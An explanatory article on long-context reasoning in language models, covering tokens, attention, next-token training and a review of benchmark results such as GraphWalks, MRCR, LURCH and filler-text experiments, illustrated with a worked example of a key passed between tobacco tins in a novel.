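# Can large language models reason over long contexts, and what does next-token training have to do with it?

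## What do long context, next-token training and reasoning mean here?

A large language model is a computer program that computes how likely each possible next piece of a text is. It writes answers, essays and program code by adding one piece at a time. Long-context reasoning means deriving an answer, in two or more dependent steps, from evidence scattered through a long input such as a contract, a codebase or a novel. Language models have often done this badly even though they write fluently. A common explanation is that they are trained to predict the next word.

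### Tokens, windows and a novel with a key in it

Models read and write text in tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. In the sentence "Chuck Mangione plays the flugelhorn", "Chuck" is one token, "Mangione" is two and "flugelhorn" is four (Cook, 2025, *The difference between tokens and words*). As a rule of thumb, a token in English is about four characters, or three quarters of a word (OpenAI, *Understanding and counting tokens*).

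A model's context window is the most tokens it can take into account at once, including those it has written itself. According to Google's *Long context*, a guide for developers, earlier models could process only 8,000 tokens, while a million tokens hold eight English novels of average length. Elsewhere, Google says a million tokens is up to 1,500 pages. At that rate, 100,000 tokens fill about 150 large pages, or some 250 pages of an ordinary paperback. Million-token windows are now common. *Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026) lists them for models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and for GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone can download. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, that model has a window of a million tokens and a maximum output of 128,000, so it could write more than a novel's length in one reply.

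As an example, suppose a novel has 100,000 tokens in thirty chapters. In chapter 1, Ruth hides a key in her tobacco tin. Owen, Dora, Felix and Hugh carry identical-looking tins, and pairs of characters later exchange tins without opening them. The key changes hands six times, with chapters between the exchanges.

| Chapter | What happens | Who has the key afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ruth hides the key in her tin | Ruth |
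| 3 | Ruth and Owen exchange tins | Owen |
| 8 | Owen and Dora exchange tins | Dora |
| 12 | Dora and Felix exchange tins | Felix |
| 14 | Owen and Hugh exchange tins | Felix (no change) |
| 17 | Felix and Ruth exchange tins | Ruth |
| 23 | Ruth and Hugh exchange tins | Hugh |
| 28 | Hugh and Dora exchange tins | Dora |
| 29 | Felix and Owen exchange tins | Dora (no change) |

Local continuation means predicting the next words from the last few sentences alone. For example, a model can complete "she turned the key in the ..." from that one sentence. Answering "Who holds the key at the end?" takes six updates, each starting from the result of the one before. The story uses tins so that a model can't answer just by finding the last mention of the key. If chapter 28 read "Hugh gave the key to Dora", that would be enough, and the length of the book would hardly matter. Instead, chapter 28 names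 two people, and the model needs the earlier chapters to work out which of them had the key.

Qin and colleagues, at the University of Edinburgh, describe the difficulty of such questions with measures that apply directly to the example:

- Evidence scope is the share of the input that the answer needs. If the hiding of the key and the six exchanges that move it take 60 tokens each, they make up 420 tokens, or 0.42% of the novel.
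- Evidence dispersion is how widely those passages lie spread through the input, measured as the fraction of all the other text that falls between the first passage and the last. If the first starts near token 1,000 and the last ends near token 93,000, dispersion is 0.92.
- Reasoning depth is the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. Here it is six updates, or seven steps if one also counts the initial lookup in chapter 1, as Qin and colleagues do.

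Scope and depth don't always increase together. "How many times do characters exchange tins?" draws on eight passages, but its depth is only two, because a reader can find each passage independently and then count them. The dispersion measure is rather coarse because it depends only on the outermost passages. Two passages at opposite ends of the book score as high as seven spaced evenly between the same points.

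### How a transformer produces a token

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention mixes information from earlier tokens into every vector, and a small network then transforms each vector separately.

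Attention is a weighted lookup. For each token the layer computes a query, a key (no relation to Ruth's) and a value, all of them vectors. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all tokens up to that point. The better the match, the more weight that token's value gets in the output:

$$\text{output}_i=\sum_{j\le i} w_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

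The weights $w_{ij}$ add up to one, $d$ is the number of entries in a query, and the condition $j\le i$ excludes later tokens. For example, at the name "Hugh" in chapter 28, a layer could put most of its weight on the exchange in chapter 23, where Hugh got his current tin.

The formula itself does not favour nearby text. Vaswani and colleagues saw this as a main attraction, because attention connects any two positions in a constant number of operations, whereas in the older recurrent networks a signal has to pass through every position in between. They also noted that averaging over many positions loses resolution, which they countered by running several attention calculations side by side. Another drawback is that comparing every token with every earlier one takes computation that grows with the square of the length, so some current models limit their long-range attention. Raschka's *Gemma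 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* describes a Google model with 60 layers, of which 50 attend only to the last 1,024 tokens and ten can attend to the whole window of 256,000. Chapters 23 and 28 of the novel are more than 15,000 tokens apart, so only those ten layers could connect them directly.

After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which in that Google model has 262,144 entries. Software picks one token, appends it to the text and starts the next pass. Within a pass, a step that depends on an earlier result has to happen in a later layer, so the number of layers limits how many such steps the model can do in sequence. But on each new pass, the model can read what it has already written. A chain of thought makes use of this by having the model write out intermediate steps before its answer, such as "after chapter 8, Dora has the key".

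The fixed number of layers needs a small qualification, because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses recurrent depth, which means it runs the same layers more than once before producing a token (Fortune, 2026, following a report in The Information). Raschka points out that this adds computation before the next token, just as ordinary layers do. The addition seems modest. According to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, a Chinese article on the model, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the depth of computation in current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

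### How developers train the model

Training begins with pretraining. Developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers inside the network, so that it gives a higher probability to whichever token actually comes next. The quantity they reduce is the next-token loss. For a text of $T$ tokens, $x_1$ to $x_T$, it is

$$L=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

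Lecture slides from Vassar College (2025) show that the loss at a single position is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right word, because the probabilities of all the wrong words drop out. Suppose the novel reads "she turned the key in the lock". A model that gave "lock" a probability of 80% has a loss of 0.22 at that word, and one that gave it 1% has a loss of 4.6. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, $e^L$, so lower means better prediction. It would be 1.25 in the first case and 100 in the second, the same as for a random choice among 100 equally likely tokens.

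The prediction behind each term in the sum can use all the preceding text in the window, not just the last sentence. If the novel ended with the words "and the key lay in the tin that now belonged to Dora", predicting "Dora" would be a next-token problem that also required six updates. But "Dora" would be only one of 100,000 tokens, all weighted equally in the average.

During training, the preceding tokens in the formula come from the text itself, not from the model's output, which researchers call teacher forcing. If the model would have put "Felix" where the novel has "Dora", training corrects that one prediction and continues from "Dora". In use, nobody supplies the right word, so the model continues from whatever it has written. Much of the argument over next-token training is about this difference.

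Developers then train the pretrained model further. In fine-tuning, they train it on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers, often with the same loss. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a grader scores them, and the update makes high-scoring responses more likely. In outcome training, a type of reinforcement learning, the reward depends on whether the final answer passes a check, so a model would be rewarded for answering "Dora" regardless of how it reached that answer.

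The leading models of late 2026 have gone through all of these stages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes pretraining followed by post-training and fine-tuning, and also examines the model's behaviour in reinforcement-learning environments. OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models to produce a long internal chain of thought before responding, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Next-token pretraining is therefore only part of how these models were trained, so a weakness in one of them isn't by itself evidence against next-token pretraining.

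### A definition of reasoning that can fail a test

For testing, a model reasons about the key if its answer depends on the passages that hold the needed evidence, its intermediate results are right, and its answer changes correctly when the evidence changes. No score on the question about the key would settle the separate dispute over whether prediction can amount to reasoning in some fuller sense.

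A right answer alone is weak evidence, because a random guess among the five characters would be Dora one time in five. If the novel were famous, a model might also recall the ending from its training text. Qin and colleagues reduce that risk by discarding every question that a screening model answered correctly without seeing the document.

An experimenter can also ask who has the key after each exchange, which checks the intermediate results. Cutting the exchange in chapter 12 checks whether the model's answer depends on the evidence, because the remaining text then leads to Hugh. A harder test is to have Dora exchange tins with Owen in chapter 12 instead of with Felix. The exchange in chapter 14, which did not move the key in the original, now moves it to Hugh, and in chapter 23 it returns to Ruth, where it stays. The right answer changes from Dora to Ruth even though the text after chapter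 12 is the same, so a model that still answers Dora is not tracking the key. Changing the colour of the tins, however, should leave the answer as Dora. A model that passes all these tests over many such novels is tracking the key by any standard an experiment can apply.

### The claim under examination

The claim is that language models fail at long-context reasoning because they learn by predicting the next token. Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025) make a strong version of this claim in their survey, *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*. They call next-token prediction the source of the models' "most persistent weaknesses", including poor long-term planning and the accumulation of errors. They say models generate text locally, without committing to a global plan, and that longer context windows don't fix this.

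This claim raises three separate questions, which are whether current models fail at all, whether they fail on long inputs in general or on questions with widely dispersed evidence or a deep chain of steps, and what goes wrong in a given failure. The best models now have little trouble finding passages (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 96.3% on a retrieval test with inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens), but a model that finds chapter 17 may still fail to update who holds the key. A model that answers "Owen" may have overlooked chapter 17, in which case the key stays with Felix until the exchange in chapter 29. It may also have read every passage but made a mistake in one update, then carried that mistake through its written steps. Some of these failures could happen in a transformer however it was trained, so we can't blame the training objective until we have examined the other causes.

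People use "next-token prediction" to mean the loss, teacher forcing or writing one token at a time. Outcome training drops the first two, but the model still writes one token at a time. Wyatt and colleagues group all three together, though they also cite evidence that transformers' internal states contain information about tokens several steps ahead. They take this to suggest that the problem may lie more in having to express ideas one token at a time than in what the model can represent. If so, a different loss would not remove it. If the loss is the problem, outcome training should make the same pretrained model markedly better at questions like the one about the key, although an improvement could also come from the longer chains of thought that such training tends to produce.

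## How well do current models reason over long inputs?

As of late 2026, the best models can find almost any passage that a question describes, even among a million tokens. They do worse when an answer requires several dependent lookups, and the leading models of early 2026 failed almost completely at some simple-looking tasks that require checking every line. Most of the informative scores are for models released before October 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes further gains in reasoning, so the scores may slightly understate what current models can do.

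### Finding a passage

The best-known early test is the needle in a haystack, which Kamradt popularised in 2023. The tester inserts one out-of-place sentence into a long text and asks a question that only this sentence answers. (Kamradt put a remark about eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park among essays about start-ups.) Mai and Attia report in *HELM Long Context*, which introduces a Stanford leaderboard, that early long-context models sometimes failed even this test. The inserted sentence is easy to find, though, because it stands out from the surrounding text and the question usually repeats some of its words.

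RULER, which Hsieh, Sun and colleagues at NVIDIA published in 2024, has 13 tasks in four groups: retrieval, tracing, aggregation and question answering. In the tracing task, which loosely resembles the question about Ruth's key, statements such as "X2 = X1" are scattered through the text, and the model must name every variable that ends up with a given value. Testers can set the input to any length. In the question-answering tasks, they lengthen it by adding only irrelevant passages, so the amount of evidence stays the same. Hsieh and colleagues found that only about half of the models they tested still did well at 32,000 tokens, although every model's advertised context window was at least that long.

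The retrieval test that developers now quote most is OpenAI's MRCR v2 (multi-round coreference resolution). The model reads a long artificial conversation in which a user keeps asking for short texts on various topics. Some requests are identical, so the user might ask for a poem about tapirs eight times and get eight different poems. At the end, the model has to reproduce a specific one, such as the second tapir poem, with a given random string in front of it.

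Mai and Attia explain that a reply without the string scores zero. A program scores any other reply from 0 to 1 by how closely it matches the right text. A score of 96% is therefore an average degree of match, not the share of conversations in which the model got everything right. A model that copies the wrong poem may also get some credit for accidental overlap.

Scores rose quickly in 2026. According to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a survey from March, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a window of only 256,000 tokens, so its results did not measure performance on longer inputs. GPT-5.4 extended the window to a million tokens, but its score fell on inputs longer than 256,000. On the version with eight identical requests, OpenAI reports that the later GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 73.8% on inputs of 512,000 to a million. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and 96.3% on the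 same two ranges. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, wrote that OpenAI may have overcome one of the ongoing challenges in the field.

This is retrieval with ordering and involves very little reasoning. A similar request about the novel would be "Quote the fifth passage in which two characters exchange tins." The model has to find the exchanges, put them in order and copy the one in chapter 17. The depth is only two, as with counting the exchanges, and the model never has to work out who has the key. A perfect score does show that a model can tell near-identical passages apart and keep track of their order over hundreds of thousands of tokens. Answering the question about the key requires both that ability and six updates.

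### Following links through a graph

GraphWalks, another OpenAI test, comes closer to those updates. The input is filled with a long list of connections between nodes whose names are meaningless strings of hexadecimal digits. The connections have a direction, so A→B doesn't imply B→A. The model must either name all the parents of a given node (the nodes that point to it) or do a breadth-first search to find all the nodes a given number of steps away from a starting node.

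In a small graph with the connections A→B, A→C, B→D, C→D and C→E, the parents of D are B and C. A search from A reaches B and C at depth one, and D and E at depth two. To find D and E, the model must first identify B and C as the nodes to continue from, just as a reader of the novel needs to know who had the key before the next exchange.

The score is F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of the named nodes that are right) with recall $R$ (the share of the right nodes that the model named):

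$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A reply that named only D at depth two would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.67. So a score of 79 out of 100 doesn't mean the model solved 79% of the problems completely.

Anthropic's June 2026 system card gives the following scores. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model as Claude Fable 5 with some safeguards removed.

| Task and input size | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
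|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents, 256,000 tokens | 99.96 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 90.1 |
| Parents, 1 million tokens | 97.5 | 95.5 | 83.3 | 58.5 |
| Search, 256,000 tokens | 91.1 | 85.7 | 85.9 | 73.7 |
| Search, 1 million tokens | 79.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 | 45.4 |

The parents task takes only one step, but the connections it needs can be anywhere in the list. Mythos 5 has practically solved it at 256,000 tokens, where four of its five runs each missed one node, all in the same problem, and the fifth missed none. When the input grew to a million tokens, its score fell by 2.5 points, compared with almost 12 points on the search task.

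The older models show a different pattern. Opus 4.8 lost 16 points on the parents task and about 18 on the search, so the longer input hurt its score on the one-step task almost as much as on the multi-step one. Most of Mythos 5's remaining errors are in the search. It may still handle each step of a search as well as it handles a parents question, because missing a node early also makes it miss every node reachable only through that one.

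Differences in scoring may account for part of the gap with GPT-5.5, because Anthropic took the GPT-5.5 figures from OpenAI's announcement and changed the published scoring so that an empty reply counts as correct when no node qualifies. Anthropic also reworded the search prompt to ask for nodes at exactly the stated depth instead of at any depth up to it. Outsiders can't repeat the million-token runs through Anthropic's public interface, because the problems slightly exceed its limit.

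The two companies' tables can't be combined into a ranking either, because OpenAI's MRCR scores cover only its own models and Anthropic's GraphWalks table has no scores for Google's models.

Anthropic then changed what it measures, and the long-context chapters of its system cards for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and Claude Fable 5.1 (September) contain only one test, ProgramBench. An agent receives a compiled program and its documentation, but not the source code, and has to write a codebase that behaves the same way. The programs range from small command-line utilities to the SQLite database. Graders run the result through automatically generated tests, more than 247,000 across the benchmark. Anthropic leaves out 34 of the 200 tasks because the original programs fail too many of their tests.

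On ProgramBench, Anthropic let Opus 5 work in five episodes, each continuing from the previous one's code with a new budget of up to a million tokens. The model passed 83% of the tests after the first episode and 93% after the fifth. In a somewhat different set-up, Anthropic reports 87.6% for Fable 5.1 and 85.4% for Opus 5. Anthropic prefers this benchmark because its episodes vary in length up to the full context window and resemble what customers do.

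That is a fair reason, but the scores are hard to interpret as evidence about long-context reasoning. Much of the text in the context window is the agent's own work, and the agent can run its code, see what breaks and try again. When a rebuilt program fails a test, the cause could be a forgotten detail from 600,000 tokens earlier or an ordinary programming mistake. GraphWalks is artificial, but the cause of a failure is much easier to identify.

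### Questions about real documents

Several tests replace lists of hexadecimal strings with contracts, reports, novels and code, which are closer to what people need an assistant to read. *LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2025) has 503 multiple-choice questions about texts of 8,000 to two million words. Human experts with 15 minutes per question got 53.7% right, and the best model at the time, OpenAI's o1-preview, got 57.7%. Random guessing among the four options would get 25%. The human score was low mostly because people can't do much with a very long document in 15 minutes, so beating it was a weaker achievement than it may sound.

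Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on models from many developers, has its own test in which a model must extract and combine information from documents of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. Another language model judges whether the answer matches the reference answer. The company's results page, *AA-LCR v1.1*, lists Kimi K3 first with 88.7%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 88.3% and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 86.3%. The later Kimi model scores lower than the earlier one, which suggests the test no longer separates the best models very well.

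Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which describes the company's methods, now lists AA-LCR as a legacy evaluation. The current index includes GDP.pdf, a test with 100 tasks from ten professional domains. In each task, the model answers in its own words from a long PDF, without tools, and passes only if its answer meets every criterion on a list. Anthropic reports in its June 2026 system card that Claude Fable 5 scored 29.8% on GDP.pdf and GPT-5.5 scored 24.9%.

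The 88.7% on AA-LCR and the 29.8% on professional PDFs come from different models, and much of the gap could come from the grading, so the scores don't show that the PDFs are about three times as hard. If an answer has to meet ten criteria and a model has an independent 90% chance of meeting each, it passes only 35% of the time. Requiring everything to be right is reasonable for a contract review, but a model can have a low pass rate under that rule even when its answers are mostly correct.

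### Using the whole input

In all these document tests, a good search could in principle narrow the input to a few pages. This isn't possible for an aggregation question like "Which character speaks most?", because answering it requires nearly the whole novel. The evidence scope is therefore close to 100%, though the reasoning depth can be quite small.

Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues built *Oolong* (2025) around questions of this type. In its synthetic half, the input is a long series of short texts, and the model may have to say which category is most common. The texts aren't labeled, so the model has to categorize each one before it can count. In the other half, the input is transcripts of one or more episodes of a Dungeons & Dragons show, and the questions are about things like dice rolls. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored below 50% on both halves at 128,000 tokens.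 Those models are now several generations old, so the scores are better evidence of how hard the task is than of how well current models do.

Small errors affect aggregation scores differently from retrieval scores. A model that labels 95% of 1,000 texts correctly still mislabels 50. Those errors will seldom change which category is the largest, but they will usually make an exact count wrong. Two aggregation questions about the same input can therefore produce very different scores even when the model labels the texts equally accurately for both.

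*CorpusQA* (2026) tests aggregation over collections of documents up to ten million tokens long. Its questions require calculations over a whole collection, and a program can compute the answers in advance. The largest collections are ten times the usual million-token window, so even a model that reasons well has to work through them in parts. At that size, the test measures the search and note-taking system around the model at least as much as the model itself.

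### One task made harder in several ways

A low score on a document test doesn't show what made the questions hard. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, Jain and Velingker (2026) started with a task that a few lines of code can solve and made it harder in one way at a time.

The model receives about 128,000 tokens of made-up words, each a random string of letters, and has to find five consecutive words that meet a condition. In the easier tasks, the condition applies to each word separately, for example that it contains a certain string. In the harder tasks, the five words must be in alphabetical order, so the model has to compare neighbours. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in 100 attempts, with each model at its high reasoning setting.

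| Task | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each word fits a pattern: find a sequence | 87 | 95 | 93 |
| The same, but find all such sequences | 99 | 93 | 59 |
| Find all, with near misses throughout the list | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Find five words in alphabetical order | 97 | 62 | 43 |
| Find the longest alphabetical run | 23 | 12 | 2 |
| Find five in order, with eight near misses scattered | 1 | 0 | 2 |
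| Find five in order, with the near misses close to the answer | 98 | 70 | 64 |

Opus 4.6 does better in the second row than in the first only because all its failures in the first were refusals to answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro's drop from 93 to 59 is real, and a little surprising, because each list contains only one matching sequence and the right answer is the same in both rows. But when asked for all sequences, the model also has to rule out the rest of the list. Finding the longest run is even harder, since the model has to keep track of the longest run so far.

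A near miss in the alphabetical task is a sequence of five words in the right order except that two neighbours in the middle have changed places. Eight of these, scattered among some 26,000 words, took Opus 4.6 from 97% to 1%. What makes this surprising is that a random list is already full of partial matches. The expected number of runs of exactly $k$ words in alphabetical order, in a random list of $n$ words, is approximately

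$$n\,\frac{k^2+k-1}{(k+2)!}$$

For $k=4$ and $n=26{,}000$ that is nearly 700, so the model had to pass over hundreds of four-word runs even when the list had no deliberate near misses. One possible explanation is that the models look for a stretch that seems sorted instead of comparing every pair of neighbours, which works only when no other stretch seems sorted.

The results with near misses close to the answer fit that explanation. Jain and Velingker suspect that a cluster of almost-sorted sequences forms a recognisable region, which leaves the model only a few candidates to compare. They also ran the task on words from real documents, with inputs of up to 365,000 tokens. Opus 4.6 scored 61% without near misses, 49% with scattered ones and 93% with clustered ones, so the cluster helped it find the answer. GPT-5.4 scored 36% with or without scattered near misses. The near-total collapse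 in the table therefore seems partly due to the use of random strings.

Another variant kept the input at 128,000 tokens but used shorter words, so the list had 60,000 words instead of 26,000. GPT-5.4's score fell from 92% to 10%. The longer list had more than twice as many places to check, which is a good reason not to measure difficulty by input length in tokens.

GPT-5.4 scored 92% there and 62% in the table on the same task because it could write up to 128,000 tokens, including its reasoning, in the first case and only 16,000 in the second. Running out of tokens was the main cause of failure throughout the study, so the scores in the table partly depend on the limit. With the higher limit, GPT-5.4 also improved on the harder variants, but it still scored lower on them than on the basic task. Jain and Velingker also gave Opus 4.6 a limit of 64,000 tokens on five questions where it had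 run out. On some it ran out again, and on others it wrote 50,000 to 60,000 tokens and then refused to answer.

Whenever a model gave a wrong sequence, the first word was already wrong, so the model had gone to the wrong place rather than just miscopied the answer. Some of the open-weight models, whose reasoning is visible, reached the right place but then expressed doubt and repeated the same line over and over. Others copied out large parts of the list.

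These results show that models from early 2026 were bad at exhaustive checking, which is a serious weakness for someone looking for one inconsistent clause in a long contract. But the tasks have much more breadth than depth, since each pair of neighbours can be compared independently of the others, so the results are weak evidence about chains of dependent steps like the one in the novel.

### What the scores hide

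Published scores usually come from high-effort settings. OpenAI reports the best result at any effort level, from its research environment or its developer interface, and notes that ChatGPT's output may differ slightly. Anthropic's standard practice is to run models at maximum effort and average five trials. The effort setting can greatly affect accuracy. On the basic alphabetical task, Jain and Velingker measured 97% for Opus 4.6 at high effort and 25% with reasoning switched off, while GPT-5.4 fell from 62% to 2%. Someone who pastes in a long report and asks for a quick answer may get accuracy much closer to the lower figures.

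In tests with real texts, a model may also know the text already. ∞Bench, a benchmark with questions about the plots of English novels, replaces the main characters' names so that a model can't simply rely on memorised facts about those names. The plot isn't disguised, though, so a model could presumably still recognise a famous novel. Qin and colleagues addressed the problem more directly by screening out questions that a model could answer without the document, although a question can remain because that model happened not to recall the answer.

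Random graphs and word lists avoid this problem, since training on general text doesn't help with them. But developers can generate as many training examples of these tasks as they like, and OpenAI has published the data for MRCR and GraphWalks. A model trained on many of these examples could score well on these tests without getting any better at reading contracts. Higher scores on several unrelated tests would be better evidence of general improvement than a perfect score on one.

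Selection can also make models look worse than they are. For *LongBench v2*, Bai and colleagues removed questions that all three screening models answered correctly or that a human expert could answer within three minutes. This keeps the benchmark useful for longer, but the score isn't an estimate of how often a model fails on ordinary questions about long documents. Some of the screening models' mistakes will also have been due to chance, so a new model of the same ability would do slightly better than they did on the remaining questions. Jain and Velingker likewise set out to find what makes scores fall, and a near-zero score on one of their variants doesn't show how often such cases come up in practice.

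### What is solved and what still fails

The best model at its best setting can reliably find a passage from a description in inputs of up to about half a million tokens, and very nearly so up to a million. Collecting all the direct links to one item is about as close to solved. Models have nearly solved questions that combine information from up to 100,000 tokens of documents, with the best scoring just under 90%. They still make enough mistakes when following a chain of links through a million tokens that their answers need checking. In early 2026, models failed almost completely at tasks that required checking every item and ruling out near misses, and the best score on GDP.pdf in Anthropic's June comparison was below 30%.

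The best models can probably answer the question about the key, because the novel has only 100,000 tokens and the chain has six exchanges, each easy to recognise. They would be much less reliable on a novel ten times as long with sixty exchanges, but these tests don't show how much of the added difficulty would come from the extra length and how much from the extra exchanges.

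## Is the difficulty in the length of the input or in the reasoning?

When the novel grows to ten times its length and the six exchanges become sixty, a model has more text to search and also more updates to make. Suppose one model finds each passage it needs with 99% probability and never makes a mistake in an update. With 61 passages to find, it answers correctly 54% of the time. Another model finds every passage but gets each update right with 99% probability, so after sixty updates it answers correctly 55% of the time. On the original novel, the two would score 93% and 94%. (These figures assume that errors are independent and never cancel out.) A chart of score against length would look the same for both models, even though one makes its mistakes in searching and the other in updating.

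A longer input could also directly make a model reason worse about evidence it has already found. To tell these causes apart, researchers have either compared many questions statistically or run experiments that change one thing at a time.

### Comparing questions about real documents

Qin and colleagues used a statistical approach in a benchmark called LURCH. They started with 323,040 questions from 26 existing sources and kept 6,550 from 17 of those sources, all about real English texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. The median text has 103,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, and the median evidence scope is 0.66%.

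If a document has $L$ tokens, of which $S$ are evidence, and $H$ tokens lie between the start of the first piece of evidence and the end of the last, then

$$\text{scope}=\frac{S}{L},\qquad \text{dispersion}=\frac{H-S}{L-S}$$

For the question about the key, with $S=420$ and $H=92{,}000$, these are the 0.42% and 0.92 from before.

To measure reasoning depth, a language model draws a graph of how the answer follows from the evidence. Each node is one operation, and an arrow means one operation uses the result of another. In the novel, seven nodes read the seven passages, and none depends on the others. Six more nodes update who has the key. The first update uses chapters 1 and 3, the next uses that result and chapter 8, and so on. The depth is the number of nodes on the longest path, so this graph has 13 nodes but a depth of only seven.

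The graph includes only steps that the answer needs, so it leaves out the exchanges in chapters 14 and 29, which a reader still has to rule out. LURCH therefore doesn't measure the kind of difficulty that Jain and Velingker created with their scattered near misses.

Four models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-4B) answered every question three times. Qin and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression, in which the expected score of model $m$ on a question from source $t$ is

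$$\sigma\Big(\alpha_t+\alpha_m+\sum_{k}\beta_k x_k\Big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The $x_k$ are the logarithms of length, scope, dispersion and depth, rescaled to make them comparable. The two $\alpha$ terms account for some sources being harder than others and some models being better than others. Each $\beta_k$ is the effect of one property when the other three stay the same.

The table converts the results into percentage points. The first two columns of figures show how much the score changes when a property rises from the 25th to the 75th percentile for its source. The last two show how much it changes when length rises between the same percentiles, for questions where the other property is low or high.

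| Property | All 17 sources | Nine sources where depth varies enough | Effect of length when the property is low | Effect of length when it is high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −1.66 | −2.12 | | |
| Evidence scope | −2.14 | −2.72 | −0.75 | −1.64 |
| Evidence dispersion | −1.10 | −0.77 | −1.13 | −2.01 |
| Reasoning depth | −1.60 | −3.02 | −1.16 | −1.82 |

Across all 17 sources, depth hurts performance about as much as length does. But in eight of them, the 25th and 75th percentiles of depth are the same, so those sources add nothing to the average. In the other nine, depth has the largest effect of the four factors, although the margins of error overlap.

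Extra length lowers scores by 1.13 points when the evidence lies close together and by 2.01 when it is spread out. This suggests that much of the harm comes from having to find or connect distant passages, since a general decline in long texts should lower scores about equally in both cases. The difference in length's effect between shallow and deep reasoning chains is not statistically significant, so LURCH does not show whether length does more harm to deep chains.

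All these effects are small. In a regression that already includes the source, the model and the length, adding the other three properties reduces the prediction error (the cross-entropy) by only 0.58%. This is probably partly because questions within a source resemble each other. Only 34% of the texts could double in length without leaving the range found in their source. Gemini 3.8 Flash also differed from the average, doing 1.55 points better on questions with a high scope.

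Two features of the design probably make depth look less important than it is. First, the two models that drew the graphs agreed on the depth in only 65.6% of cases, and random errors in a measurement usually shrink its estimated effect. Second, where a source didn't mark its evidence, Qin and colleagues kept a question only if a Gemini model answered it correctly all three times from the extracted evidence alone. This is a sensible check on the evidence, but it removes questions whose reasoning is hard even in a short text.

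Questions high on both dispersion and depth had the lowest scores, 8 points below average. This is weak evidence that dispersion and depth worsen each other's effects, because 62% of these questions come from SciTrek, which requires counting and comparing across scientific articles. Without SciTrek, the gap between deep and shallow questions with dispersed evidence shrinks from 6.7 points to 0.8.

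LURCH is also observational. Questions with dispersed evidence may be harder for reasons that nobody measured, and only an experiment can rule that out.

### Adding text that doesn't matter

The simplest experiment keeps the question and the evidence the same and adds irrelevant text. *Same Task, More Tokens* (Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg, 2024) did this with true-or-false questions that need two facts. For example, the question is whether Ethan is in a marble-floored room, and the two facts, in separate paragraphs, are that Ethan is in John's living room and that this room has a marble floor. As the input grew from about 250 tokens to 3,000, the average accuracy of five models fell from 92% to 68%, where guessing would get 50%.

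In one version of the experiment, Levy and colleagues padded the input with copies of the two relevant paragraphs, so the models didn't have to search for them among irrelevant text. Accuracy still fell for every model as the input grew, though less for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Models of that generation evidently had trouble with length itself. Current models handle far longer inputs, so the study is now mostly of historical interest.

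Levy and colleagues also had models predict the next word of the same texts. As the texts got longer, next-word accuracy rose while accuracy on the questions fell (a correlation of −0.95). This is a good reason not to use prediction accuracy as a stand-in for reasoning over long texts, though it doesn't show that better predictors reason worse.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to rule out retrieval failures in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They put the evidence at the start of the input, the question at the end and up to 30,000 tokens of filler in between. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question, and counted any wrong character as a failure. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, passed this check on 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but its accuracy on the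 questions fell by 24.2%.

The essays used as filler in that run might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues repeated the test with blank space. Accuracy still fell. Moving the evidence to right before the question didn't prevent the loss either. Finally, they masked the filler, so that the attention calculation skipped it completely while the evidence and the question kept their positions. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's accuracy fell from 97% to 47% on adding up three numbers from a list, from 86% to 67% on school maths, and from 63% to 42% on MMLU. Since the masked filler was excluded from attention, the length itself seems to have caused these drops.

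But a later replication undermines that reading. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) reproduces the drop with masking, then compares masked filler with the same filler left visible. On a 32,000-token retrieval task, small models scored 96% to 99% when neutral filler was visible and only 48% to 54% when it was masked. Masking leaves a gap of thousands of empty positions, which never occurs in training, so the masked runs measure how badly a model handles unfamiliar input rather than the effect of length.

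Blank space also seems to be an unusual input. In the same replication, a very small model scored 59.1% on MMLU without filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of visible neutral text and 36.0% with the same amount of white space. The comparison stops at 4,000 tokens, so longer neutral text might still lower MMLU scores further.

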